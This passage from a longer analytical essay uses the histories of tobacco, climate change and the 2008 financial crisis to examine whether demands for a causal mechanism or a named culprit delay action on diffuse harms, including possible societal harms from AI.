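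Fisher was right that such a gene exists. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) explains that in 2008 several research teams linked variants in one region of chromosome 15 to lung cancer, and that variants there also affect smoking. But the effect is small. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) reports that, among people who smoke the same amount, those with two copies of the variant have about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer. By Cornfield's reasoning, a gene of that strength can't account for a relative risk much above 1.7, however common it is among smokers.

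### A verdict without a mechanism

American officials called smoking a cause of lung cancer before the gene or the mechanism had been identified. The Surgeon General declared in 1957 that the evidence increasingly pointed to heavy smoking as a cause, and in 1959 that smoking was the main cause of the increase in lung cancer. When four health organisations asked President Kennedy in 1961 to set up a commission, his officials hesitated, but the reason they gave was that experts still disagreed about how much lung cancer smoking caused, not that the mechanism was unknown.

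Surgeon General Luther Terry then appointed ten experts who had taken no public position on smoking. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, note that the Tobacco Institute, an industry body, was among the organisations that could strike any name from the list of candidates. The committee judged the evidence by five criteria: the consistency, strength and specificity of the association, the order of events, and whether everything made sense together.

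The US Surgeon General's advisory committee considered 24 case-control studies and seven studies that followed people over time, and all of them had found a link between smoking and lung cancer. In those seven, smokers died of lung cancer at about 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. In the laboratory, researchers had put tobacco smoke or its residues into animals' lungs and airways but had failed to produce lung tumours, except possibly in dogs. The committee still concluded in its 1964 report that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. If it had required an experimental demonstration of the pathway, it would have had to withhold judgment.

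Hill explained the reasoning in a lecture the following year. He said biological plausibility helps the case for a suspected cause but cannot be required, because it depends on what biologists know at the time. One of his examples was the surgeon Percivall Pott, who noticed in the eighteenth century that chimney sweeps had unusually high rates of cancer, when biologists knew nothing that could support or refute the idea. Hill also thought the evidence needed should depend on the action. He would restrict a drug for pregnant women on slight evidence, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes they enjoyed.

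The molecular evidence came in 1996, when Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues showed that a chemical formed from benzo[a]pyrene, a compound in tobacco smoke, damages a tumour-suppressing gene at the points where lung tumours often have mutations. If governments had waited for that result, they would have acted 46 years after Doll and Hill's first study and 32 years after the Surgeon General's report.

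A very strict demand for a pathway has that drawback, and few people would defend one. In 1950, a more lenient reviewer might have accepted as a pathway that people inhale smoke, that smoke may contain a carcinogen, and that cancer appears decades later. By 1964, a study of 402 men had also found abnormal changes in smokers' lung tissue. The history is therefore evidence against requiring every step, but not against asking for a rough account of how the harm might happen.

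The tobacco case also provides only limited evidence that demanding a pathway caused delay. Kennaway's work seems to have suffered from that demand, and Doll remembered widespread disbelief. But the first official American statement came just seven years after the 1950 study, and much of the delay after 1964 had other causes.

Without a mechanism, experts also had more trouble recognising harms with weaker associations. Those who wrote the Surgeon General's reports in 1964 and 1982 relied heavily on the strength of an association, and Parascandola and colleagues found that they accepted none as causal if its pooled odds ratio was below 3. For cancer of the oesophagus, the ratio was 2.38 in 1964, when the committee did not accept smoking as a cause, and 3.11 in 1982, when the second group did. For bladder cancer, the ratios were 2.28 and 2.02, and neither group accepted smoking as a cause.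 Scientists have since clearly linked smoking to both cancers.

Many diffuse harms would look more like bladder cancer than lung cancer. If AI made a common problem such as loneliness 20% more frequent, it might be hard to separate that effect from everything else that had changed, even with a large study. Knowing something about how AI could cause the harm would then be more valuable, because it could support statistical evidence too weak to persuade anyone on its own.

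### Causing cancer and causing one person's cancer

Once researchers have established a cause, they can estimate how much harm it does without tracing a single case. The attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure, or, as *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* describes attributable risk, the part that people could in theory prevent. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2005), in *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking*, followed the British doctors for 50 years and found 16.9 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year among lifelong non-smokers and 249.0 among current cigarette smokers. The attributable fraction among the smokers is

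(249.0 − 16.9) / 249.0 ≈ 93%.

In a whole population, the share of lung cancer deaths due to smoking also depends on how many people smoke. If half did, the average death rate would be (249.0 + 16.9)/2 ≈ 133, and smoking would account for (133 − 16.9)/133 ≈ 87% of those deaths.

This subtraction can't show that smoking is a cause. If Fisher's gene had explained the whole association, the same death rates would still have given 93%, but giving up cigarettes would have prevented none of the deaths. The calculation is informative only because other evidence had already ruled out the gene.

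Nobody can tell from death rates which smokers died of lung cancer because they smoked. Out of 1,000 smokers who die of lung cancer, smoking accounts for about 932 deaths, and about 68 would have happened anyway. Lawyers call the claim that smoking causes lung cancer general causation, and the claim that it caused Mr Smith's lung cancer specific causation. Rothman and Greenland (2005) point out that smoking isn't sufficient for the disease by itself, so other conditions must combine with it in each case. The NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test allows for this.

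For lung cancer the gap between the two claims is small, because a smoker's disease is very probably due to smoking. For weaker causes the gap can be very wide. If RR is the relative risk, the attributable fraction among exposed people is (RR − 1)/RR, which is above one half only when the exposure more than doubles the risk. Suppose a product raises the rate of some illness by 30% among its users, so that 13,000 of them fall ill instead of 10,000. The product has made 3,000 people ill, but the chance that it caused any given case is only about 0.3/1.3 ≈ 23%. In a court that requires each person to show that the product more likely than not caused their illness, all 13,000 could lose if these numbers were their only evidence.

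Someone who will take an AI harm seriously only after seeing an identifiable victim is asking for specific causation. That standard would exclude the 3,000 cases, and it would still exclude them if there were 300,000, which is screening bias by the definition used here. Comparing rates of illness avoids this problem and still meets the demand for something observable. Climate scientists can similarly estimate how much warming raised the odds of a heatwave.

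### A harm with culprits

Tobacco is a much worse test of the demand to name an actor, because a few large companies made most of the cigarettes and hid what they knew. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". In 2006, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the major American companies had spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking.

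Researchers could discover the harm without considering who made the cigarettes. Doll and Hill's table has no row for manufacturers, and their conclusion would have been the same if smokers had grown their own tobacco. The manufacturers became important later, when people wanted compensation and needed identifiable companies to sue. In 1998, the four largest companies reached a settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, under which they would pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

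The industry's influence also makes it hard to tell what caused the delay. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues wrote that people would have regarded the evidence as beyond dispute if the product had been new and had not supported a large industry skilled in persuasion. The missing mechanism was no longer the obstacle by the time of the first federal warning, which Bommasani and colleagues date to 1966. That warning was a single line stating that smoking may be hazardous. The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, while a bill in South Dakota would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet.

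Smoking was also unusually easy to study. Death certificates recorded the outcome, millions of people had never smoked, the dose varied, and the effect was enormous. Gradual disempowerment has none of these advantages. Tobacco shows that very good observable evidence can make up for an unknown mechanism, but this doesn't help when both are missing. People also remember tobacco because the warning was right, while other health scares have proved unfounded.

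### Demands for evidence in AI policy

The tobacco story now features in an argument about AI regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responded to calls for policymakers to wait for better evidence. One came from members of Congress who opposed a California safety bill in 2024 because there was little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Another was *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit heavily to a response.

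Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard would lead governments to neglect whatever is hard to measure. For example, developers can easily find and remove openly prejudiced statements from a language model's answers, but subtler biases in how it describes groups of people are harder to detect and tend to remain. They also mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

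Of these examples, subtle bias is a diffuse harm that builds up over millions of answers, while the loss of Challenger was a discrete one. Waiting for observed damage holds back warnings about both kinds. Opponents of the California bill, for example, were rejecting a discrete risk that had a culprit and a pathway but no victims yet. Casper and colleagues therefore have a case against demanding past harm as proof, but that demand is different from the concreteness requirement, and it doesn't single out diffuse risks.

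They also argue that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess which concern AI. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the 2024 letter on the California bill, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The three sound alike, but someone who says the evidence is too weak can be wrong about tobacco and right about AI, and the only way to find out is to look at the evidence.

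According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article did not list industry ties held by five of its 17 authors. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the article's claims.

S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company, went too far in calling a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". When nobody believed Doll and Hill, they gathered better evidence and had the first results within three years. Fisher's demand was useful too, because it led Cornfield's team to work out what a hidden cause would have to look like. The tobacco companies' demands were different because the companies already had much of the evidence they claimed to be waiting for.

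*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from businesses cited less evidence than those from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. It is little help in judging whether companies try to delay regulation, because the study counted the sources people cited, not how often they asked for more proof.

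Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it and often produce information, as nutrition labels do. Weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it makes process rules that produce information more urgent. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, assessing risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting on how people use AI after its release. They call the costs of simple registration practically negligible, which seems fair, but independent assessments of every major model would cost more.

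Hill would probably have recognised the distinction, since he too wanted stronger evidence for more intrusive measures. The distinction also gives the two sides much to agree on. Bommasani became a lead writer of the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed the safety bill. The report accepts much of Casper and colleagues' case, though it is not a direct reply to them. It counts simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical reasoning as evidence, and points out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. It concludes from the history of tobacco that companies should have to publish information about risks and that outsiders should be able to check it.

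The remaining disagreement is mostly about when to go further. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. This is a sensible question, but answering it requires a comparison group. Doll and Hill could compare smokers with non-smokers. If nearly everyone comes to use AI assistants, researchers studying how the assistants affect people's judgment or friendships may find no similar group of non-users. This is a reason to start collecting data early.

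Both the California report and Casper and colleagues recommend collecting reports of harmful incidents. This should work well for discrete harms, but it would not have worked for smoking. A doctor who reported one patient's death from lung cancer could not have known that cigarettes were responsible, and 9,287 such reports would not have shown it either unless someone had also asked healthy people whether they smoked.

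## Climate change, where the mechanism was known but no one culprit existed

Scientists could explain global warming long before it did damage, whereas doctors counted lung cancer deaths for decades before anyone could explain them. John Tyndall showed in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council put the figure at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. By then scientists could trace how burning coal warms the planet and quantify each step.

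Climate change has no single culprit, because nearly everyone contributes to it. Billions of people burn fuel or buy things made by burning it, and hardly any of them could noticeably change the climate by stopping. Climate change therefore meets the pathway demand about as well as a future harm can, but fails a strict actor demand. If people ignore diffuse harms because there is no culprit, we would expect them to have ignored climate change despite the science.

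Governments were slow to act on climate change, but they did not ignore it. *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions* (Heede, 2013) lists scientific warnings going back to a 1965 report by the US president's advisers. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the evidence, and agreed on a climate treaty in 1992. The panel said in 1990 that the warming so far might still be largely natural, and did not report a discernible human influence until 1995. Governments signed a treaty about a harm with no single culprit before anyone had clearly detected it, because they found the mechanism convincing.

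The treaty did not stop emissions from growing. By Heede's figures, half of the industrial carbon dioxide and methane released between 1751 and 2010 entered the air after 1984. The concreteness requirement might help explain the slow start, but it does not explain well what happened after 1992, when climate change had plenty of attention and too little action. Some philosophers and psychologists think the lack of a single culprit explains this inaction too.

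### A bicycle theft in six versions

The philosopher Dale Jamieson argued in *The Moral and Political Challenges of Climate Change* (2006) that many people don't see climate change as an urgent moral problem because it looks so unlike a typical wrong. In a typical wrong, one person deliberately harms another, we can identify both people and the harm, and everything happens close together in time and space. Jamieson began with a case that has all these features and then altered it:

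| Case | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jack steals Jill's bicycle | Nothing |
| 2 | Jack and other strangers, acting independently, each take one part of it | A single culprit |
| 3 | Jack takes one part from each of many bicycles, including Jill's | A single victim with a large loss |
| 4 | Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop, which starts a chain of events that costs Jill hers on another continent | Intention, and closeness in space |
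| 5 | Jack uses up materials needed for making bicycles, so Jill, who lives centuries later, can't have one | Intention, and closeness in time |
| 6 | Jack and many strangers independently start a chain of events that deprives many future people in another part of the world of bicycles | All of these |

Cases 2 to 5 each change the original theft in a different way, and case 6 combines the changes. In case 2, Jill could still call Jack a thief, though he took only a pedal. In case 4, he only bought something from a shop. By case 6, Jamieson says, it is difficult to identify the agents, the victims or the causal link between them, so it is difficult to blame anyone. Yet some people have still acted in a way that harms others, which he regards as the core of a moral problem. He thinks climate change has much the same structure as case 6, but with far worse consequences.

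The series shows how many things people may mean when they say that a harm has no culprit. Jamieson relied on his readers' intuitions, so it is not evidence about how people react. An experimenter could show each case to a different group and ask how wrong Jack's behaviour was and how much they would spend to prevent the loss. The second answer matters more to a funder. Someone might think that Jack did nothing wrong in case 5 and still want to save the materials for Jill.

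Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, disputes this diagnosis. According to Kingston, in *Climate Change as a three part ethical problem*, Gardiner thinks that climate change is a clear case of ethical responsibility and that the trouble is that institutions have failed to respond. Jamieson's own essay partly supports this view, because he describes two obstacles that would remain even if voters had a clear culprit to blame. Many of the people whom warming will harm most, including future generations and citizens of other countries, have no part in American politics, and some opponents of action deliberately spread disinformation.

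### The missing moustache

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the best-known version of the psychological argument in a Los Angeles Times essay, reposted on his blog as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). He argued that human brains evolved to respond to threats that come from people with intentions (global warming "lacks a mustache"), offend moral feelings, seem immediate, and happen suddenly. In his account, terrorism has all four features and global warming has none.

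Much of this is conjecture. Gilbert cited no experiments in the essay. He wrote it after a newspaper editor asked him why people weren't more worried, and he said on his blog that the answers "came quickly". His claim about intention has the most support, since Ames and Fiske later found that people overestimate damage when they think somebody meant to cause it. Gilbert's example was that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which he said kills 250,000 to 500,000. But anthrax is also rare and unfamiliar, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intention.

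Gilbert supports his claim about moral feelings with a joke, that millions would protest if eating kittens caused global warming. The claim may well be true, but nobody has tested it. The editor had already objected to his claim about immediacy, pointing out that people save for retirement and give up smoking. Gilbert replied that foresight is a recent and unreliable addition to the brain. That is hard to check, and it doesn't explain why foresight should work for pensions but not for the climate.

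To illustrate gradual change, he imagined a refrigerator whose hum rises so slowly over several weeks that nobody notices. It is plausible that a person in a kitchen would miss such a change, but less plausible that a government would, because it can compare this decade's thermometer records with the last decade's.

Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff gave a more systematic account in *Climate change and moral judgement* (2012), which reviewed psychological research and identified six obstacles to action. Climate change is abstract and complicated, and nobody intends it. People who feel accused tend to defend themselves, uncertainty lets them hope for the best, political groups disagree about what counts as a moral issue, and the victims seem far away in time and space. Several of these tendencies have experimental support, but much of it comes from studies of other moral questions. Markowitz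 and Shariff inferred that these tendencies also hold back climate action, but did not measure how much of the delay each one caused. Only the lack of intention is closely related to the actor demand.

Both accounts struggle to explain the response to ozone depletion. Refrigerators and spray cans were releasing chemicals that slowly destroyed the ozone layer. Nobody intended the damage, people could neither see nor feel it happening, and much of the harm was still to come. Chemists described the mechanism in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which now obliges them to phase out the main chemicals responsible. A supporter of Gilbert could answer that people found a "hole" in the sky and the threat of skin cancer unusually vivid. But the difference in cost between addressing ozone depletion and addressing climate change seems at least as important as any difference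 in how the two problems feel. A few manufacturers made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could develop substitutes at a tolerable price, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy.

### One summer with and without emissions

Even people who accepted that emissions warm the planet could not say whether emissions had caused a particular disaster, because disasters such as heatwaves also happen by chance. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, instead estimated how much human influence had raised the odds of the heatwave. In a passage quoted in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave* (2004), they called it "ill-posed" to ask whether human influence had simply caused the heatwave, since almost any such weather might have occurred without it.

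First they chose a threshold. The average summer temperature across a large part of Europe and the Mediterranean had to be at least 1.6°C above its 1961–1990 average, which had happened in 2003 but in no other year since records began in 1851. They then used a climate model to estimate the probability of such a summer with human influence on the climate, P₁, and without it, P₀. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the formula for the fraction of the risk attributable to people:

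FAR = 1 − P₀/P₁.

Stott and colleagues' best estimate was that human influence had made such a summer about four times as likely. If the chance would have been 1 in 1,000 without emissions (an invented figure), it was 4 in 1,000 with them, and

FAR = 1 − 0.001/0.004 = 0.75.

This means that three out of every four summers that hot would not have occurred in a climate without human influence. It doesn't mean that people supplied 75% of the heat, and it can't show whether 2003 was one of the three. The attributable fraction for smoking uses the same arithmetic and likewise can't show whether smoking caused a particular person's illness.

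The estimate is uncertain. Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* says the risk increased by a factor of 2 to 10, which corresponds to a fraction between 50% and 90%. Stott and colleagues were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk, and a doubling is roughly what a court's "more likely than not" standard requires.

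The IPCC also noted that the study covered average temperatures over a whole summer and much of a continent, and that a short heatwave in one city would need a more detailed model. Stott and colleagues assumed that warming raised the average temperature without changing how much summers vary. There was some evidence that European summers had become slightly more variable, which could also make extreme heat more common.

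Climate scientists had no second Earth without emissions to use as a comparison group, so they had to simulate one. They could do this only because they understood how emissions warm the planet well enough to calculate what the climate would have been without them. Researchers who study AI may need a similar simulation if they run out of non-users to study, but they don't yet have a model of society that would let them calculate what people's jobs, friendships or governments would have been like without AI.

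### Finding culprits among the producers

Event attribution connects a heatwave to human emissions in general. To connect emissions to particular organisations, Heede collected figures from company records, some from as early as 1854, for the coal, oil, gas and cement that the largest producers had sold. He calculated how much carbon the fuels contained, subtracted the part that went into products such as plastics and road surfaces, and added emissions from the producers' own operations, such as methane leaks.

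He traced 63% of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers. Of these, 50 were investor-owned companies, 31 were state-owned companies, and nine were current or former centrally planned states. Responsibility that had seemed to be spread over billions of people could now be attributed largely to a short list of producers.

But the list depends on where one looks in the chain. About 89% of the emissions that Heede traced came from burning the fuel:

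(365.7 + 120.1 + 329.6) / 914.3 ≈ 0.89,

where the figures are billions of tonnes from oil, gas and coal, divided by the total. Customers did most of that burning. Lecture notes on Jamieson's *Climate Change, Responsibility, and Justice* give his alternative, which is to hold the 500 million people who emit half of the world's carbon primarily responsible, wherever they live. The same tonne of carbon dioxide can count against the company that pumped the oil, the motorist who burned it and the government that licensed the well. Goodhart, in *Climate Change and the Politics of Responsibility*, treats responsibility as something that people construct through political struggle, and the choice between these lists is hard to settle by measurement alone.

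Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, went further and estimated the damage each producer had done. They ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with all the world's emissions and again without those of one company. Chevron's emissions accounted for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020. They then estimated how much hotter each company's emissions had made the five hottest days of the year in each region, and used the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income.

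They concluded that extreme heat caused by 111 producers' emissions cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share was about $2 trillion. A single company's effect is much harder to estimate for one event than over 30 years. Chevron's share of the losses from the 2003 French heatwave was $3 billion, but the range ran from $50 million to about $7 billion. For a 2010 Russian heatwave, the range included a small gain.

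Removing one emitter at a time is a but-for test. It works better here than it did for the 1,000 farms around a lake, because the estimated damage has no single threshold. Each percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 added about $834 billion to the losses, so a large producer is a but-for cause of part of the harm, just as a single meal containing lead is.

One weakness of the test is that Callahan and Mankin held the rest of the economy constant, including the global oil trade. If Chevron had never existed, other companies would probably have sold some of the same oil, so the world would have avoided less than $2 trillion of damage. A court can use the estimate to see how much harm followed from Chevron's products, but a regulator would need a different calculation to find out what closing Chevron would achieve.

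The estimated losses also depend on the starting date. A producer responsible for 5% of emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses if the count begins in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it begins in 1977, and $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990. ExxonMobil made its first reported accurate projection of global warming in 1977. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of date to the courts. Their estimates exclude the benefits of fossil fuels, which they acknowledge have been immense.

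Someone writing a threat model for a diffuse AI risk could borrow Heede's approach and trace millions of small decisions to the few companies whose systems made them possible. That would satisfy a lenient version of the demand that a threat model name an actor. Tracing the decisions this way would be useful if those companies could prevent the harm by changing their products, but much less so if customers would switch to a competitor's.

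### What the world court decided

Governments argued about the same difficulty before the International Court of Justice (2025), which delivered an advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July. Some participants said nobody could establish causation because climate change is so diffuse, while others wanted the court to presume causation. The judges found neither position convincing.

The judges separated responsibility from reparation. A state can be held responsible for breaching an obligation even if the breach did no damage. An injured state has to prove causation only when it seeks reparation, by showing "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its injury. The judges thought this standard flexible enough for climate change.

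In the court's view, a state acts wrongfully if it fails in its duty to protect the climate, not merely because it emits greenhouse gases. It might fail in that duty by granting exploration licences, subsidising fossil fuels or not regulating private companies. The judges also noted that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to emissions. An injured state may therefore pursue one responsible state without pursuing the others.

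The court could satisfy the demand for an actor by asking which countries had failed to fulfill their obligations, so it didn't need to find the country that caused a flood. This method works only once obligations have been established, which took decades of treaties for climate change. No comparable treaties specify what a government must do about, for example, citizens' declining influence over an economy run by AI.

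The ICJ's advisory opinion was unanimous but not binding (Slaughter and May, *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States’ climate-related obligations*). Proving that a particular breach caused a particular injury may also remain difficult. In the blog post *Material contribution*, the barrister Holt (2026) says that the causation tests in ordinary injury law do not naturally fit climate harms, because lawyers developed them for smaller problems in a different era.

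### If there had been a single culprit

Suppose that a country can avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide for C dollars, that this prevents D dollars of damage worldwide, and that a share s of the damage would have fallen on the country itself. A government that considers only its own citizens will act alone if

s × D > C.

Suppose C is $50, D is $200 and s is 5%. The country then spends $50 for each tonne it avoids and saves itself $10. The world gains a net $150 per tonne, but the country loses $40, so it does better by letting others pay, which economists call free-riding.

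This calculation is the same however many countries are emitting. If one country were responsible for every tonne, and everyone knew it, it would still lose $40 on each tonne it avoided unless the others could make it pay for the damage. Identifying a culprit helps when somebody has power over the culprit, as police do over a bicycle thief, but no police force has that power over a large state.

The history of the negotiations supports this explanation. Before governments met in Kyoto in 1997, Brazil proposed dividing the burden according to how much warming each country's past emissions had caused. According to Heede, the developed countries refused, arguing that they could not be responsible for emissions before 1990 because they had not known about the problem. He replies that this ignores the warnings published since the 1960s. Negotiators already had a formula for assigning responsibility,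 but the countries that would have borne the largest share of the burden rejected it.

Resistance continued after the court's opinion. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 8 to support the opinion, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026). The resolution had been weakened after pressure from major emitters, even though it was non-binding, according to The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026).

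Companies had their own reasons to resist, and some, like the tobacco companies, spread doubt about science they understood. Naming them has not yet cost them much in court. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded and that none had led to liability damages. Researchers at LSE describe proposed legislation that would shield companies from any share of responsibility. Naming a culprit can even make action harder, because an identifiable culprit has more reason than anyone to lobby against it.

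Better attribution has had some effect. Callahan and Mankin count more than 100 new climate lawsuits a year since 2017, and Vermont has passed a law intended to make polluters pay for damage. If Heede's list had existed in 1970, campaigners might have won such laws sooner. But cost, free-riding and lobbying seem enough to explain most of the delay after 1992, and each would have delayed action against a single culprit too. Climate change is therefore good evidence that a harm can get onto the agenda without an identifiable culprit, but only weak evidence that demanding one caused neglect.

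### Why people believed the warning

The demand for a causal pathway fares much better in this history. Someone who said only that industry was upsetting the balance of nature would have given governments in 1979 nothing to test and no reason to single out carbon dioxide. The National Research Council's panel estimated how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would produce. If the gas had accumulated for several decades and temperatures had not risen, the panel would have had to admit a serious mistake.

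People with a strong reason to hope the warning was wrong could also check it. According to Callahan and Mankin, fossil fuel companies have accurately predicted climate change since the 1970s. Their scientists could start from the same physics as everyone else and reach the same conclusion without sharing environmentalists' values.

Governments treated the main steps of the pathway as enough to justify research and a treaty, even though details were missing. The 1979 estimate of warming ranged from 1.5°C to 4.5°C, partly because nobody knew how clouds would respond, and scientists could say little about which towns would flood or when. Researchers later used finer detail for other purposes, such as estimating the odds of one hot summer or the damage done by one company.

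The argument for gradual disempowerment describes a series of steps but has no numbers comparable to those for climate change. Nobody can say, for instance, how much less responsive a state would be to its citizens if AI companies paid half of its revenue. Even a rough estimate, with a range as wide as that of the 1979 climate estimate, would make the argument easier to check and harder to dismiss.

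However, it would be a mistake to demand that much precision before giving a harm any attention. Arrhenius's first estimate was nearly twice the one made 83 years later. Physicists could take that long because carbon dioxide absorbs heat the same way in every century, but the relationship between a government and its taxpayers may change as soon as either starts using AI.

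## Financial crises that no single bank caused

Bank supervisors had legal power over the banks they watched, whereas no government could force another to cut its emissions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors could demand a bank's accounts, send in inspectors and order its managers to take fewer risks. If they still overlooked a danger building up across many banks, the way they looked for danger is a more likely explanation than a lack of power.

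Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors mostly looked at banks one by one. Claudio Borio, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, explained why in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003). He argued that this kind of supervision makes most sense as a way of protecting depositors, who lose money when their own bank fails, whatever happens to the others. Any failure, however unimportant to the economy, could also damage a supervisor's reputation. And someone examining a single bank can treat house prices as a given, because one bank hardly affects them.

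Borio argued that a system of sound banks can collapse because of what each bank does to stay sound, and that an economy can survive the failure of several banks. Many officials believed instead that crises start when one institution fails and the trouble spreads through unpaid debts and panic, which implied that supervisors could keep the system sound by keeping every bank sound. Economists call the danger of a system-wide collapse systemic risk, a term that the EU's AI Act uses for something else.

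Borio wanted supervisors to decide how large a loss the whole financial system could bear, then limit each bank according to how much it added to that loss. An investor with a portfolio similarly checks which investments tend to fall together. Supervisors were instead comparing each bank with the average of similar banks, which does not reveal the risk if all of them have made the same bet. Borio called the system-wide approach "macroprudential" and acknowledged that supervisors already did some of it, such as monitoring banks' exposure to property prices. But they were reluctant to adjust their standards for the sake of the wider economy. In the early 1990s, the Federal Reserve worried that another American agency was increasing the overall risk by tightening its standards for property lending.

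### Ten prudent banks

Borio's example was a financial firm that responds to danger by selling assets and lending less. This is sensible for one firm, but if every firm does it, prices fall and all of them may end up worse off.

Ten banks each hold 100 of the same asset, financed by 95 of debt and 5 of equity, which is what the owners would keep after repaying the debt. A rule limits each bank's assets to 20 times its equity, so all ten are at the limit. The price then falls by 1%, leaving each bank with assets of 99 and equity of 4. The rule now allows each bank to hold only 80, so it sells 19 and uses the money to reduce its debt to 76.

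Together the banks sell 190. If every 100 sold lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by another 1.9%, and each bank's equity becomes

80 × (1 − 0.019) − 76 = 2.48.

A bank with equity of 2.48 may hold only 49.6 in assets. It holds 78.48, so it must sell 28.88, more than it sold before.

| Round | Each bank sells | Further fall in price | Equity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 1.90% | 2.48 |
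| 2 | 28.88 | 2.89% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 27.22 | 2.72% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 10.83 | 1.08% | 0.37 |

After that the sales become very small. The price ends about 9.5% below where it started, and each bank has lost about 93% of its equity, all because of an initial 1% fall.

A supervisor who tested the rule on one bank would have approved of it. If only one bank had been at its limit, its sale of 19 would have lowered the price by just 0.19%, and after a few smaller sales it would have been left with equity of about 3.82.

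No single bank could have stopped the collapse either. If nine banks sell in the first round and the tenth refuses, the price still falls by 1.71%, and the tenth bank's equity drops to 2.31, below the 2.48 it would have had by selling. It has also broken the rule. If all ten had refused, each would have kept equity of 4. The collapse is therefore a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

Supervisors could prevent the collapse by temporarily allowing assets of up to 25 times equity. No bank would then have to sell, since 99/4 is 24.75. For this reason, supporters of system-wide supervision want banks to build up extra equity in good times and be free to use it in bad ones. The allowance would be risky if the first fall in price reflected a lasting loss, because the banks would then face any further losses with less equity.

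The result also depends heavily on how many outsiders are willing to buy. If 100 of sales lowered the price by only 0.1%, each bank would end up with equity of about 3.82, the same as if it had sold alone. A supervisor would therefore need to know how far prices fall when many banks sell at once, and no single bank's accounts contain that information. Even so, the fire sale, like global warming, causes harm through a clear pathway, though no single actor is to blame.

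### Rajan's warning

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at a Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers and economists on Alan Greenspan's tenure as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Rajan (2005) argued that investment managers' pay encouraged them to take risks that rarely went wrong but would be disastrous when they did, because such risks could produce good returns for years. Their pay also encouraged them to copy one another, since a manager who loses money along with everyone else is less likely to be blamed.

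Many firms could therefore be exposed to the same rare event without their investors realising it. In his speech at the conference, Rajan added that banks might stop lending to one another if some suffered losses and nobody knew which ones. Something very like this happened in 2007 and 2008. Rajan had claimed only that economies might be more exposed to financial turmoil "under some conditions", and he proposed changing managers' incentives.

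The paper was widely criticised at the time, as Indiaspora recounts. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called its premise misguided. Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in a 2005 commentary on the paper that the new financial instruments had made institutions more robust by spreading risk among more investors.

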